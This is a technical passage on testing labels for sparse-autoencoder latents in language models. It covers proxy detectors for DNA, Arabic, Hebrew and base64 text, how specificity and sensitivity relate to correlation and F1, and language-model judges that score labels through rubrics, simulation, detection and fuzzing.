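This maximum can carry a positive score past the end of a sequence. Ten three-letter DNA tokens score +73.5. If the next token is " is", its three forbidden characters (a space and two letters) lower the total by 57.6 to +16, so the proxy still marks " is" as DNA. A tester can prevent this by restarting the sum at every forbidden character. The script proxies don't have this problem, because a single foreign character makes the whole string non-Arabic.

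### Rules for repetition, questions and topics

Other proxies use the order of tokens instead of their characters. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied latents in a two-layer language model. Some respond to repeated text. If "board" followed "black" earlier in a passage, the model predicts "board" when "black" appears again, a behaviour called induction. For a latent that seemed to represent "'board' is next by induction", the proxy marked any token whose earlier occurrence in the text was immediately followed by "board".

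Kissane and colleagues wrote two looser rules for other latents, and they call both proxies crude. For "in a question starting with 'Which'", the proxy marks the ten tokens after "Which", stopping early at punctuation. This leaves out the end of a long question and includes sentences such as "Which is why she left". For "in a text related to pets", the proxy marks every token after a word from a handmade list, such as "dog", "pet" or "canine", even if the text has since changed subject.

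### Rules fitted to the latent

A program can also derive a rule from the latent itself. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) does this for ordinary neurons, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applies an improved version to latents. The method starts with short token sequences that activate the latent and replaces tokens one at a time with padding. If replacing a token doesn't affect the activation, the rule uses a wildcard in its place.

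Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, derived rules from the model's weights. The simplest kind fires when one token appears anywhere after another, such as "then" after "If". About 100 of these rules gave a good description of most of the latents they studied in GPT-2 small, although the fit was generally worse in higher layers. They also found rules of absence, in which another token suppresses the latent. Someone who writes a rule from activating examples will probably miss these, because the examples don't include the suppressed cases.

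A proxy for testing a label has to come from the label's wording. A rule fitted to the latent's activations is useful for finding out what the latent responds to, but it cannot test the label. For example, a latent that fires only on French recipes would match its fitted rule well even if its label were "French text".

### Which concepts allow a proxy

A concept can have a proxy detector if a program can decide from the text alone whether the concept is present. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a formal language for labels that helps to sort concepts this way. A "symbol" is an exact string, such as "color". A "lexeme" covers the forms of a word, such as "colors" and "coloring". A "field" covers a category of meaning, such as "red", "blue" and all other colours.

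A script can detect a symbol with a text search and a lexeme with a list of word forms. Some semantic fields, such as the days of the week, are small enough to list, but most are open-ended. A list of politicians is never complete, and many of the names on it also belong to other people. A label can also restrict a pattern to a context, such as colour words in writing about politics. A word list can't reliably separate "Green Party", which would count, from "green apple", which would not.

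Boggust and colleagues found that labels in later layers used more fields and combined more parts. Proxies are therefore easiest to write for latents in early layers. This means a set of latents chosen because they have proxies will not represent the whole SAE. Bricken and colleagues concede that a simple proxy would be hard to define for most of their latents, such as one for text about fantasy games.

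Games with fixed rules are an exception, because a program can work out abstract facts about them exactly, which is rarely possible for ordinary prose. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, studied models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello. A program can replay the moves in a chess transcript to compute whether a knight is on a particular square, even though the transcript doesn't record the board.

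### Checking the proxy before trusting it

Errors in a proxy can predictably lower the measured specificity or sensitivity of even a perfect latent. Consider a latent that fires on all 1,000 tokens of a concept and nowhere else. If the proxy is too narrow and finds only 800 of those tokens, the latent's measured specificity is 0.80 and its sensitivity is 1. If the proxy is too broad and marks all 1,000 plus 250 others, the measured specificity is 1 and the sensitivity is 0.80.

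Rare concepts need a very accurate proxy. If a concept has a base rate of 0.13% and the proxy wrongly marks 0.1% of all other tokens, 43% of the tokens it marks are errors. A perfect latent would then have a measured sensitivity of only 0.57.

The first check is to run the proxy on strings whose answers are known. For DNA, these should include sequences with spaces, line breaks, lower-case letters and the letter N (an unknown base), as well as capitalised words that use only the letters A, C, G and T. For base64, the negative examples should include hexadecimal strings, web addresses and random passwords. This check is quick and finds gross mistakes, but it covers only the cases the tester has thought of.

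The next check is to label a sample by hand. For example, *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of the rules that security software uses to detect attacks, has a detector for revisions that suppress false alarms. A person labelled 60 revisions that the detector had marked and 60 that it had not, the latter made up of 15 from each of four groups. The labels on the marked revisions give the detector's precision. To estimate recall, the study reweights the missed cases by group size, as described earlier. The labeller saw the revisions in random order and without the programmers' comments, which the study later used as separate evidence.

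A DNA proxy could be checked in the same way. The unmarked text might be grouped into long runs of capital letters, biology articles, computer code and everything else. The labeller should not see whether the latent fired, since that could influence their judgement of doubtful cases. Fifteen items per group are too few for a rare concept, because even if none of the 15 is a missed instance, the miss rate could still be as high as 18%.

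Anyone who corrects the proxy after this check needs fresh text to measure it again. *The Exclusion Ratchet* points out that improving a detector on a corpus is not evidence that it works on that corpus. In *Routing Without Embeddings*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write text-matching patterns for 128 groups of latents and revise them using 13,394 documents, then tested the final patterns on 6,641 others. The average agreement between patterns and latents on the new documents was 0.47, where 1 means they rank the documents identically and 0 means no relation. The patterns could use punctuation, layout and symbols but not topic words, so the figure shows how closely patterns based on surface form alone can match the latents.

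Reading the cases where proxy and latent disagree is also informative, but it can bias the result. Kissane and colleagues found 68 tokens in a million where their "board" rule applied and the latent did not fire. They read all 68 and judged that "board" was clearly not the word to predict, often because a stronger repetition in the text pointed to another word. They also found that some of the latent's false alarms were looser repetitions that the rule had missed.

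These explanations are plausible, but accepting any of them means deciding the disagreement in the latent's favor. A tester who corrects a proxy only where it disagrees with the latent will keep raising the latent's score and will never find the cases where both are wrong. The first explanation also changes the label from "this token came before 'board' earlier" to "'board' is likely to come next because of an earlier repetition". The tester should record the new label, change the rule to match and measure again on other text.

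A proxy can match a latent accurately even if the latent responds to a different concept that usually occurs in the same places. Kissane and colleagues tested two such alternatives. If the latent responded to any repetition, it would fire throughout a repeated sequence of random tokens, but it fired only where "board" was next. If it responded whenever the model predicted "board", it would fire after "the student ran her fingernails on a chalk", but it fired there only when they added "chalkboard" earlier in the sentence.

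## Comparing a latent with its proxy: Arabic, DNA, base64 and Hebrew

Bricken and colleagues compared these four proxies with four latents from an SAE with a width of 4,096, which they had trained on the activations of the 512 neurons in a small one-layer language model. Several latents can respond to the same concept, so for each concept the researchers mainly studied the latent that was most active on it. They chose these latents because they were easy to test, so the results can't be generalized to the rest of the SAE. But a person can read the text where a latent and its proxy disagree, and the four cases show how much this can change the conclusion.

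### Specificity at each level of activation

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic latent fires. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5.

If the latent fired at random, 0.13% of its firings would be on Arabic script. Only a quarter of its weakest firings are on Arabic, but that is still about 190 times the chance rate.

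How much the weak firings matter depends on what the latent is used for. In this one-layer model, a firing at 6 affects the logits about twelve times as much as a firing at 0.5. Bricken and colleagues therefore also plot the firings weighted by activation, and find that most of the latent's total activation comes from Arabic script. The table applies this weighting to 1,000 firings. The two activation levels and the number of firings at each are invented, but the shares of Arabic script are the reported 25% and 98%.

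| Activation | Firings | Firings on Arabic | Total activation | Activation on Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 230 | 58 | 115 | 29 |
| 6 | 770 | 755 | 4,620 | 4,530 |
| Total | 1,000 | 813 | 4,735 | 4,559 |

Specificity is 81% when all firings count equally and 96% when they are weighted by activation. The weighted figure is better for judging how the latent affects the model's predictions, at least in a one-layer model. For deeper models, Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they have no conclusive argument that larger activations have larger effects. The unweighted figure is better for someone who treats every firing as an alarm, because a weak false alarm takes as long to check as a strong one.

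Weighting can also hide a second meaning. If the 172 weak firings on other text were all on chemical formulas, they would make up less than 2% of the total activation, and the weighted plot would barely show them.

Specificity also rises with activation in other latents. One member of the team rated 412 bands of activation from 162 latents and neurons, without knowing which were which. Stronger bands fitted a latent's overall interpretation better than weaker ones.

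For these ratings, the team spaced the bands evenly between zero and the latent's maximum activation. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) uses deciles, so each band holds a tenth of the firings. If most firings are weak, even spacing leaves very few examples in the top bands, while deciles put all the strong firings into the last band or two. A specificity figure for a band should be reported with the number of firings it is based on. For the DNA latent, all ten random examples above an activation of 6 were DNA, but that result is compatible with a true specificity as low as 0.72.

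*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) tested how well SAE latents detect known concepts in images and text, and found similar F1 scores whatever share of the strongest activations it used. It suggests, as one possible reason, that the sparsity penalty reduces the contrast between strong and moderate activations. The result does not rule out the difference between bands described above, because F1 can also stay level when specificity rises and sensitivity falls by a similar amount.

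### What weak firings on other text can mean

When a latent fires weakly on text that seems unrelated, the simplest explanation is that the proxy is too narrow. For example, the Arabic proxy excludes the spaces in an Arabic sentence. The remedy is to correct the proxy.

The latent may also point in slightly the wrong direction, which Bricken and colleagues suggest could make it behave inconsistently at low activations. Suppose the model represents Arabic and Hebrew script by two perpendicular directions, and the latent's encoder direction, of length one, is tilted ten degrees from the Arabic direction towards the Hebrew one, with an offset of −1.5. Text with a strength of 10 in the Arabic direction gives an activation of 10 × cos 10° − 1.5, or 8.3. Text with the same strength in the Hebrew direction gives 10 × sin 10° − 1.5, or 0.2, so the Arabic latent fires weakly on it. Many of the real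 Hebrew latent's weak firings are on other languages with non-Latin scripts.

A latent's activation could also measure confidence, as Bricken and colleagues remark that it often seems to correspond to "intensity" or "confidence". For example, an opening bracket after the name of an Egyptian town is sometimes followed by the same name in Arabic. If the latent fires weakly in such places, and Arabic script is present or about to begin in some of them, a specificity of 25% is about what we would expect from a weak signal, and the label should mention the likelihood of Arabic script.

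Finally, the latent may have a second meaning. Bricken and colleagues don't believe their latents are completely monosemantic, and say some polysemanticity may be hidden in the low activations.

Reading a sample of the weak firings helps tell these causes apart. Firings on related scripts suggest a tilted direction, and firings just before Arabic text suggest confidence. A cluster of firings on an unrelated subject suggests a second meaning. The causes can also occur together, so a sample may contain some of each.

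Bricken and colleagues trained another one-layer model on the same data from a different random starting point, trained an SAE on it, and looked for the latent that best matched the Arabic one. This second latent was more specific than the first at activations between 0 and 1. The kind of text and the proxy were the same for both, so if the weak firings came only from ambiguous text or a narrow proxy, the two latents should have had about the same number of them. At least some of the first latent's weak firings therefore seem to come from a defect in that latent, which fits a tilted direction or a second meaning better.

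### Disagreements that turn out to be the proxy's errors

In the DNA case, most of the latent's apparent false alarms were on real DNA. Bricken and colleagues read random examples at four levels of activation, including zero. In all but two of the cases where the latent and the proxy disagreed, the latent had fired on a DNA sequence that the proxy's strict four-letter alphabet excluded, such as the groups of three in "TGG AGT". Counting these firings as false alarms would have lowered the latent's measured specificity, even though the firings were correct.

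The latent also fires on the apostrophe and hyphen in "5'-TCT". Biologists write 5' for one end of a DNA strand, so DNA nearly always follows these two characters, though they are not DNA themselves. Bricken and colleagues removed the latent's contribution from the model's activations and ran the rest of the model. Its predictions of the DNA that followed got worse, so the firing is useful to the model, but the label "DNA sequence" is still incorrect for those characters. A label such as "DNA sequence, or a sign that one is about to start" would cover both kinds of firing.

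The base64 proxy has the opposite fault, because it also marks hexadecimal strings. The base64 latent doesn't need to fire on these, since another latent predicts them. Every hexadecimal token on which it doesn't fire then counts as a miss, even though the text isn't base64.

For Hebrew, some of the disagreements come from the wording of the label. Many of the latent's strong firings that the proxy rejects are on spaces and punctuation. A space between two Hebrew words is part of Hebrew text but isn't a Hebrew character, so a firing there is a hit under the label "Hebrew text" and a false alarm under "Hebrew characters". The weak firings on other scripts are false alarms under both labels.

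A disagreement between a latent and its proxy may be an error in either one, so someone has to read the text before counting it against the latent. Strong activations that the proxy rejects are a good place to start. In both the DNA and Hebrew cases, they revealed text that the proxy had wrongly excluded, and correcting one proxy rule can resolve many disagreements at once. When strong activations are false positives, they are also more likely than weak ones to affect the model's output.

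Synthetic data removes this source of doubt. *SynthSAEBench* generates activations from 16,384 known features, so latents can be compared with the features directly instead of with a proxy, and every disagreement is an error of the latent.

### Misses where another latent fires

In the random examples that Bricken and colleagues show, the Arabic latent fails to fire on five instances of the prefix "ال" ("al-"), the Arabic equivalent of "the". The proxy correctly identifies these characters as Arabic script, so these are real misses by the latent. Another latent specific to Arabic script fires in exactly those five places.

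When the tokenizer splits a letter into two tokens, the latent also misses the first one, and a third latent fires there. Bricken and colleagues mention a fourth that also responds to Arabic and related scripts. Each of these latents fires on some of the text that the label "Arabic script" assigns to the main one.

The latents that fill these gaps are specific to Arabic. This matters because some latent is active on almost every token, so another latent firing on "al-" would explain very little by itself. Five examples are too few to show that the division is exact. A tester could check it by collecting every "al-" in a large corpus and counting how often the second latent fires when the first does not, and how often it fires elsewhere.

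This pattern resembles absorption, in which a more specific latent fires in place of the general one on some instances of a concept. Whatever the cause, the label "Arabic script" overstates what the main latent covers, and a monitor that used only this latent would miss the definite article.

Hebrew has a similar division. Most characters in the basic Hebrew block begin with the byte D7, and when the tokenizer splits such a character, a separate latent fires on that byte and predicts the one that completes it. Bricken and colleagues think this may explain some of the main latent's misses. These misses aren't errors in the proxy, because in UTF-8 D7 always begins a character from the Hebrew block. Scoring whole characters instead of tokens would remove them.

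The main base64 latent doesn't fire on single digits, such as a 4 between two groups of letters, but another latent does. If another digit had followed the 4, the tokenizer would have joined the two into one token, so the next token is unlikely to begin with one. A separate latent for digits is useful because it can lower the probability of tokens that begin with a digit.

The DNA latent may not fire on the first few tokens of a sequence, when there is still little evidence that the text is DNA. In one example, the proxy fired one token earlier than the latent did, and because the text was DNA, this was a miss. The SAE has no other DNA latent to cover such misses, and by the end of a long sequence the DNA latent is the only one active. These misses would lower sensitivity much more on short sequences than on long ones, and scoring whole snippets would hide most of them.

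The ReLU turns both −0.1 and −20 into 0, which hides how far a latent was from firing. *Curve Detectors*, a study of image-model neurons, therefore plots the values before the ReLU. A tester could do the same to check whether the Arabic latent comes close to firing on "al-" or is strongly negative there. Values just below zero would suggest that a slightly different threshold could recover the misses, while strongly negative values would suggest that the encoder excludes the prefix.

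### Correlation as a joint measure

Bricken and colleagues summarize each comparison with the Pearson correlation between the latent's activation and the proxy. This is 1 when two quantities rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation. The researchers also measured the correlation between each latent and its best match in the second model.

| Latent | Correlation with the proxy | Correlation with the matching latent |
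|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

Sampling error is not the main concern with these numbers. The Arabic figure comes from 40 million tokens, and at a base rate of 0.13%, about 52,000 of them should be Arabic script.

For yes-or-no signals, the correlation has a simple connection with the two measures of a label. Let π be the share of tokens on which the latent fires, β the share on which the concept is present, and j the share on which both happen. The correlation is then

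r = (j − πβ) / √( π(1 − π) β(1 − β) )

If both signals are rare, 1 − π and 1 − β are close to 1. If they also coincide much more often than chance, πβ is tiny compared with j. Leaving out these small corrections gives

r ≈ j / √(πβ) = √( (j/π) × (j/β) )

Here j/π is specificity and j/β is sensitivity, so the correlation is about the square root of specificity times sensitivity.

The French latent from the first section has a specificity of 0.90 and a sensitivity of 0.54. The approximation gives 0.697, and the exact correlation is 0.695. *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall* (2023) proves the general result for the limit in which tokens where the latent is correctly silent vastly outnumber all others. The MCC, or Matthews correlation coefficient, is the Pearson correlation for yes-or-no data. *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification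 Systems* (2021) gives an exact formula that also contains the share of concept-free tokens on which the latent is silent and the share of silent tokens that are concept-free. Both shares are close to 1 when the concept is rare and the latent is rarely active, so the approximation omits them.

Like F1, the correlation can't show which of the two claims in a label has failed. The correlation is √0.36, or 0.6, for a latent with a specificity of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.4, for one with those values swapped, and for one with 0.6 on both measures.

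The square-root rule helps explain the low correlation for base64. If both signals were yes-or-no, a correlation of 0.38 would mean that specificity times sensitivity was about 0.14. Bricken and colleagues found the latent quite specific to base64, so low sensitivity must account for most of the shortfall. If specificity were 0.95, sensitivity would be about 0.15, and the latent would fail to fire on about six in seven of the tokens that the proxy marks.

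Bricken and colleagues believe the main reason is that the proxy is too broad and includes, for example, hexadecimal strings. Suppose half of the marked tokens were hexadecimal and the latent fired on none of them. Removing them from the proxy would double the measured sensitivity and multiply the correlation by √2, to 0.54. For the correlation to reach the Arabic latent's 0.74 this way, about 74% of the marked tokens would have to be hexadecimal. The explanation is plausible, but measuring how much of the gap it accounts for would require a corrected proxy. Some of the gap must also come from the latent not firing on single digits, which is not an error in the proxy.

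The Hebrew correlation of 0.55 also seems too low to have a single cause. If every Hebrew character took two tokens and the latent fired only on the second, sensitivity would be 0.5 and, with perfect specificity, the correlation would be 0.71. The firings on punctuation and other scripts would lower it further.

When a concept is rare, small errors in the proxy can greatly affect the correlation. *Beyond Top Activations* makes the same point about mistakes by people rating concepts in images. In the previous section's example, a proxy that wrongly marked 0.1% of tokens outside the concept cut a perfect latent's measured sensitivity to 0.57. The latent's correlation with that proxy would be 0.75, about the same as the real figure for Arabic.

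### Why graded activations make the rule rough

The square-root rule treats every firing as equal, but Bricken and colleagues correlated the proxies with the latents' actual activations, which vary in strength. When the proxy is yes-or-no and both signals are rare, the rule becomes

r ≈ √(specificity × sensitivity) × m / s

where m is the latent's mean activation on its hits and s is the root mean square of its activation over all its firings (the square root of the average squared activation). The last factor, m/s, can be below or above 1.

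The correlation is lower when the latent's activation varies among the hits. Suppose a latent fires on every instance of a concept and nowhere else, with an activation of 1 on half of the instances and 9 on the other half. Then the mean activation m is 5, the root mean square s is √41, or 6.4, and the correlation is 0.78, even though specificity and sensitivity are both 1.

When false alarms are weak, they hardly affect the correlation, so it is higher than the square-root rule gives. Suppose a latent fires with an activation of 5 on every instance, and 19% of its firings are false alarms with an activation of 0.5. Its specificity is 0.81, so the square-root rule gives a correlation of 0.90. But s is only 4.5, so m/s is 1.11, which raises the correlation to 0.999.

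These two effects make it unreliable to calculate sensitivity from a reported correlation. For the Arabic latent, with a specificity of 0.81 and a correlation of 0.74, the square-root rule would give a sensitivity of 0.74² / 0.81, or 0.68. If m/s were 0.9, sensitivity would be 0.83, and if m/s were 1.1, it would be 0.56. A tester who wants sensitivity should count firings and misses at a fixed threshold and report the result beside the correlation.

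Graded activations also help explain why every latent in the table correlates better with its match in the second model than with its proxy. The activations of two matched latents can rise and fall together across instances of the concept, whereas a yes-or-no proxy has the same value for every instance. Some gap between the two correlations would therefore remain even with a perfect proxy.

The gap is widest for base64, where the latent's correlation is 0.85 with its match and 0.38 with the proxy. If the latent fired erratically, its correlation with the match would also be low, so most of its disagreement with the proxy must be systematic. The high correlation does not confirm the label, because two SAEs trained in the same way on similar models could both assign single digits to another latent. The two main base64 latents would then agree closely while missing the same part of the concept.

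## Testing specificity with a language-model judge, and what label scores leave out

Testing a label such as "neuroscience" or "public transport" requires a reader, because no short program can decide whether a passage fits it. People are too slow to do this for thousands of latents, so researchers mostly use language models. Some ask the model to rate whether text on which the latent fired fits the label, which measures specificity. Others give the model the label and ask it to predict where the latent fires. Most published label scores come from such predictions, and these scores usually depend much more on specificity than on sensitivity.

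### A rubric for four latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

In a study published on Anthropic's website in May 2024 and on arXiv in May 2026, Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus as the judge. For each of four latents, they drew about 1,000 firings from the SAE's training data. The judge rated how well the highlighted text matched the label on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The label is irrelevant to the whole context, compared with ordinary internet text |
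| 1 | The label is only vaguely related to the context, or is related but not near the highlighted text |
| 2 | The label is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the context near it |
| 3 | The label cleanly identifies the highlighted text |

The researchers plotted how often each rating occurred at each level of activation. For all four latents, the judge rated text that strongly activated the latent as highly consistent with its label, and the ratings fell as the activations weakened. The researchers also checked some of the ratings by hand.

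The Golden Gate Bridge latent fits this pattern, as described earlier. The brain science latent fires on discussions of neuroscience books and courses, but also on cognitive science, psychology and related philosophy. Its specificity would therefore be lower under the label "neuroscience". The tourist attraction latent responds to the Eiffel Tower, the Tower of Pisa and the Sistine Chapel, among others.

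The transit infrastructure latent fires strongly on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes. It fires weakly on text such as mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for a part. These might be false alarms, or the label might be too narrow, since wormholes and through-holes are both passages from one side of something to the other.

Templeton and colleagues suggest that a latent may fire strongly on central examples of a concept and weakly on related ideas. They are not very concerned about the weakest activations. They have also seen that rounding small activations to zero can raise specificity without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse. This rounding can reduce sensitivity, as can any higher threshold.

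They chose these latents because the labels were straightforward, which makes the ratings more reliable but the latents less typical. For a fairer comparison, they applied the rubric to randomly chosen latents and to randomly chosen neurons from the preceding layer. The latents were significantly more specific, which supports the claim that latents improve on neurons, but a latent can be more specific than a neuron and still have many false alarms.

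### Turning ratings into a specificity

Calculating specificity from a judge's ratings requires a cutoff for counting the concept as present. Suppose a judge gives 700 of 1,000 firings a 3, 150 a 2, 100 a 1 and 50 a 0. Specificity is 0.70 if only a 3 counts, and 0.85 if a 2 also counts. The tester should choose the cutoff before seeing the ratings.

The judge also makes mistakes. Let a be the share of true cases that it accepts, e the share of false cases that it wrongly accepts, and p the latent's true specificity. The share of firings the judge accepts is then

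observed = pa + (1 − p)e

Solving for p gives

p = (observed − e) / (a − e)

If the judge accepts 95% of true cases and rejects 90% of false ones, then a is 0.95 and e is 0.10. An observed specificity of 0.85 then implies a true specificity of 0.75 / 0.85, or about 0.88. With this judge, a perfectly specific latent would have an observed specificity of 0.95, and a latent that never fired on its concept would have an observed specificity of 0.10.

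With this judge, the correction raises observed values above 0.67 and lowers those below it. A band of weak activations with an observed specificity of 0.25 has a true specificity of about 0.18. The real decline from strong to weak activations is therefore steeper than in the uncorrected ratings.

The judge's error rates have to be estimated from cases that a person has labeled, and these estimates can be the largest source of uncertainty. With 1,000 ratings, sampling error adds only about 0.03 on either side of the corrected 0.88. But if the judge's 95% rate was measured on 100 true cases, its confidence interval is 89% to 98%, which alone could put the corrected specificity anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95. Labeling more cases by hand would reduce the uncertainty more than collecting more ratings.

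The cases used to measure the judge's error rate should come from the latent's own firings. Almost any judge will correctly mark a random web page as not about the Golden Gate Bridge. But when a latent with that label fires on the wrong text, the text is often about another bridge, and the judge is more likely to make a mistake. An error rate measured on random pages would therefore be too low.

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) compared several smaller judges with GPT-4o on a three-point scale in *FADE*. GPT-4o mini agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the passages where GPT-4o found no sign of the concept, 79% where it found the concept clearly present, and only 45% where it found the concept partly present. The smallest model they tried, Llama 3.2 1B, agreed on only 21% of the passages where GPT-4o found the concept clearly present. These figures measure agreement with GPT-4o, which can differ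 from accuracy because two models can make the same mistake.

Puri and colleagues discard the partly present cases when they compute their scores. This removes the least reliable ratings, but also many of the firings that make a label doubtful. In the example above, dropping the 1s and 2s would leave 700 matches out of 750 and raise the specificity to 0.93.

### Predicting firings from the label

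In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a different test for neuron labels, called simulation. A language model reads the label and a passage and predicts the neuron's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Templeton and colleagues ran a version of this test on 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, and the latents again scored higher.

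Paulo and colleagues estimate that using Llama 3.1 70B to score 100,000 latents by simulation, on 100 passages each, would cost about $3,600, or $18,700 if the model had to predict one token at a time. To save money, researchers usually simulate only a few passages per latent, typically a mix of those that activate it most strongly and random text.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, described two less expensive tests in July 2024. In detection, the judge reads the label and several passages and predicts which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activated the latent. Paulo and colleagues put the cost for 100,000 latents at $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing. They argue that ignoring activation strength loses little, because latents are so sparse that most of their variation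 is between firing and not firing.

The two tests reveal different faults. A label that names the right tokens but omits the context in which they activate the latent can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection. For example, a judge that knows only that a latent responds to the word "of" can recognize correctly marked tokens, but it can't tell which of the many passages containing "of" activate the latent.

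EleutherAI also found that in fuzzing, the judge often accepted incorrectly marked passages, even though the marks were on random tokens. Each latent had 50 correctly marked passages and 20 incorrectly marked ones, so a judge that accepted everything would have been right 71% of the time. EleutherAI therefore reported balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two groups, which would be 50% for that judge.

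Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of 81 labels and found rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. But the raters judged how well a label described the activation in a passage, much as in Templeton's rubric, so agreement with them is mainly evidence that a score measures specificity.

### Precision and recall change places

Simulation, detection and fuzzing use the label to predict when the latent fires, so precision and recall swap meanings, as they do in the framework of Oikarinen and colleagues.

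| Quantity | Latent as detector | Label as predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firings on which the concept is present (specificity) | Precision | Recall |
| Share of the concept's instances on which the latent fires (sensitivity) | Recall | Precision |

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" covers every firing, so it has perfect recall, but its precision is poor because it also matches "bus stop" and "stop sign", where the unit doesn't fire. In terms of how the unit responds to "stop", specificity is high and sensitivity is low. Simulation still gave the label a high score. The paper describes this as an "illusion" of interpretability and predicts that it will get worse as SAEs grow and their latents become more specific.

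The meanings of "sensitivity" and "specificity" can depend on whether the label or the latent is treated as the detector. Paulo and colleagues credit labels written from the strongest activations with higher specificity but lower sensitivity, meaning that these labels are better at ruling out passages where the latent doesn't fire and worse at covering weak firings. If the latent is the detector, failing to cover weak firings lowers specificity instead.

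*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* measured both precision and recall, but only for the wildcard patterns described earlier, because running GPT-4 on enough text to measure precision would have been too expensive. A program built each pattern from up to 16 firings and measured its recall on 16 others. One pattern had precision 0.97 and recall 0.56, so the latent fired on nearly every match, but the pattern described only about half of the latent's firings. Another had precision 0.06 and recall 0.05, so it was almost useless as a description. Sixteen firings are too few to measure a single latent's recall precisely. If 0.56 means nine of the 16, its confidence interval is 0.33 to 0.77.

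Averages over many latents are more informative. At a similar sparsity, patterns for TopK latents had more than 1.5 times the recall of patterns for ReLU latents and more than 0.9 times their precision. The study cites this as evidence that TopK latents fire spuriously less often.

### How 95% accuracy can go with 2% sensitivity

Detection tests usually contain about as many silent passages as activating ones. Paulo and colleagues used 100 of each per latent, and Boggust and colleagues used 50. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) gives the judge four of each. Almost all passages in real text are silent, so a small error rate on them matters far more there than in these samples.

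Suppose a latent fires on 0.1% of tokens, and its label correctly classifies 95% of a sample in which the latent fires on half the tokens. If the label is equally accurate on both halves, it matches 95% of the tokens where the latent fires and 5% of the tokens where it doesn't fire. In a million tokens, the label matches 950 of the 1,000 where the latent fires and 49,950 of the other 999,000. The latent fires on only 950 of the 50,900 tokens that match its label, so its sensitivity is 0.019.

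The errors can also be split unevenly. Every row below gives the same accuracy.

| Firings that match the label | Silent tokens that match the label | Accuracy on the half-and-half sample | Sensitivity in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 95% | 1 |
| 90.1% | 0.1% | 95% | 0.47 |
| 91% | 1% | 95% | 0.08 |
| 95% | 5% | 95% | 0.02 |
| 100% | 10% | 95% | 0.01 |

Reporting the two halves separately would help, but 100 silent tokens are too few to tell the first three rows apart. Even if 1% of silent tokens matched the label, more than a third of samples of 100 would contain no match.

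The effect is weaker when the test scores whole passages. If the latent's firings are scattered, it fires in about 3% of 32-token passages, and the same 95% accuracy on both halves gives a sensitivity of 0.38. But many latents fire much less often. Paulo and colleagues say that activating examples make up less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts for each latent. At 0.01%, the sensitivity would be 0.002.

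### Which metrics fall when a label gets worse

Oikarinen and colleagues applied the two checks described earlier, which make a concept too narrow or too broad, to 18 metrics. A metric's score should fall in both checks, and the table gives, for several common metrics, the share of units for which it fell by more than 0.001. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, and AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve.

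| Metric | Half the instances deleted | Instances doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| AUC | 95% | 59% |
| Rank correlation, on strongest and random inputs | 80% | 60% |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% |
| F1 | 94% | 99.8% |
| Pearson correlation | 99% | 99.9% |

Only five metrics passed, scoring at least 90% on every version of the checks. They were the last three in the table, cosine similarity, and intersection over union, which is the number of hits divided by the number of inputs where the unit fires, the concept is present, or both.

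The failures come mainly from rare concepts. Suppose a label perfectly matches a latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens. Doubling the concept's instances by adding random tokens cuts sensitivity from 1 to 0.5. But the added instances cover only one in a thousand of the tokens where the latent is silent, so balanced accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9995, while F1 falls from 1 to 0.67. In simulations with concepts present in more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall fell when the instances doubled.

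In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used units whose function they already knew, such as the output neurons of an image classifier. They measured how well each metric separated correct labels from incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Pearson correlation scored 0.88 on average, AUPRC 0.84, F1 0.81 and AUC 0.77. Correlation's score dropped to 0.66 when they calculated it on a mixture of random inputs and those that activated the unit most strongly.

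A good metric therefore can't make up for a bad sample. In the example with 2% sensitivity, F1 is 0.95 on the half-and-half sample and 0.04 in the corpus. The metrics that failed are also still in use. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports AUCs for detection and fuzzing, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports them for detection.

### Four separate measures in FADE

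Kim and colleagues point out that the same label can also receive conflicting scores on different measures. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that the standard measures of interpretability did not correlate with one another for SAEs trained on image models. Puri and colleagues therefore report four measures separately.

*Clarity* tests whether the label is precise enough to produce text that activates the latent. A language model writes passages from the label, and the score compares the latent's activations on these passages with its activations on random ones. For *responsiveness*, a judge rates natural passages from several levels of activation, and the score measures how well activation separates passages with the concept from those without it. Both scores run from 0 for no separation to 1 for complete separation.

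*Purity* uses the same rated passages but averages precision over all possible thresholds, so it falls when unrelated text also activates the latent strongly. It is the closest of the four to specificity. *Faithfulness* tests the latent's effect on the model's output by changing the latent's activation and measuring how much more often the model writes about the concept.

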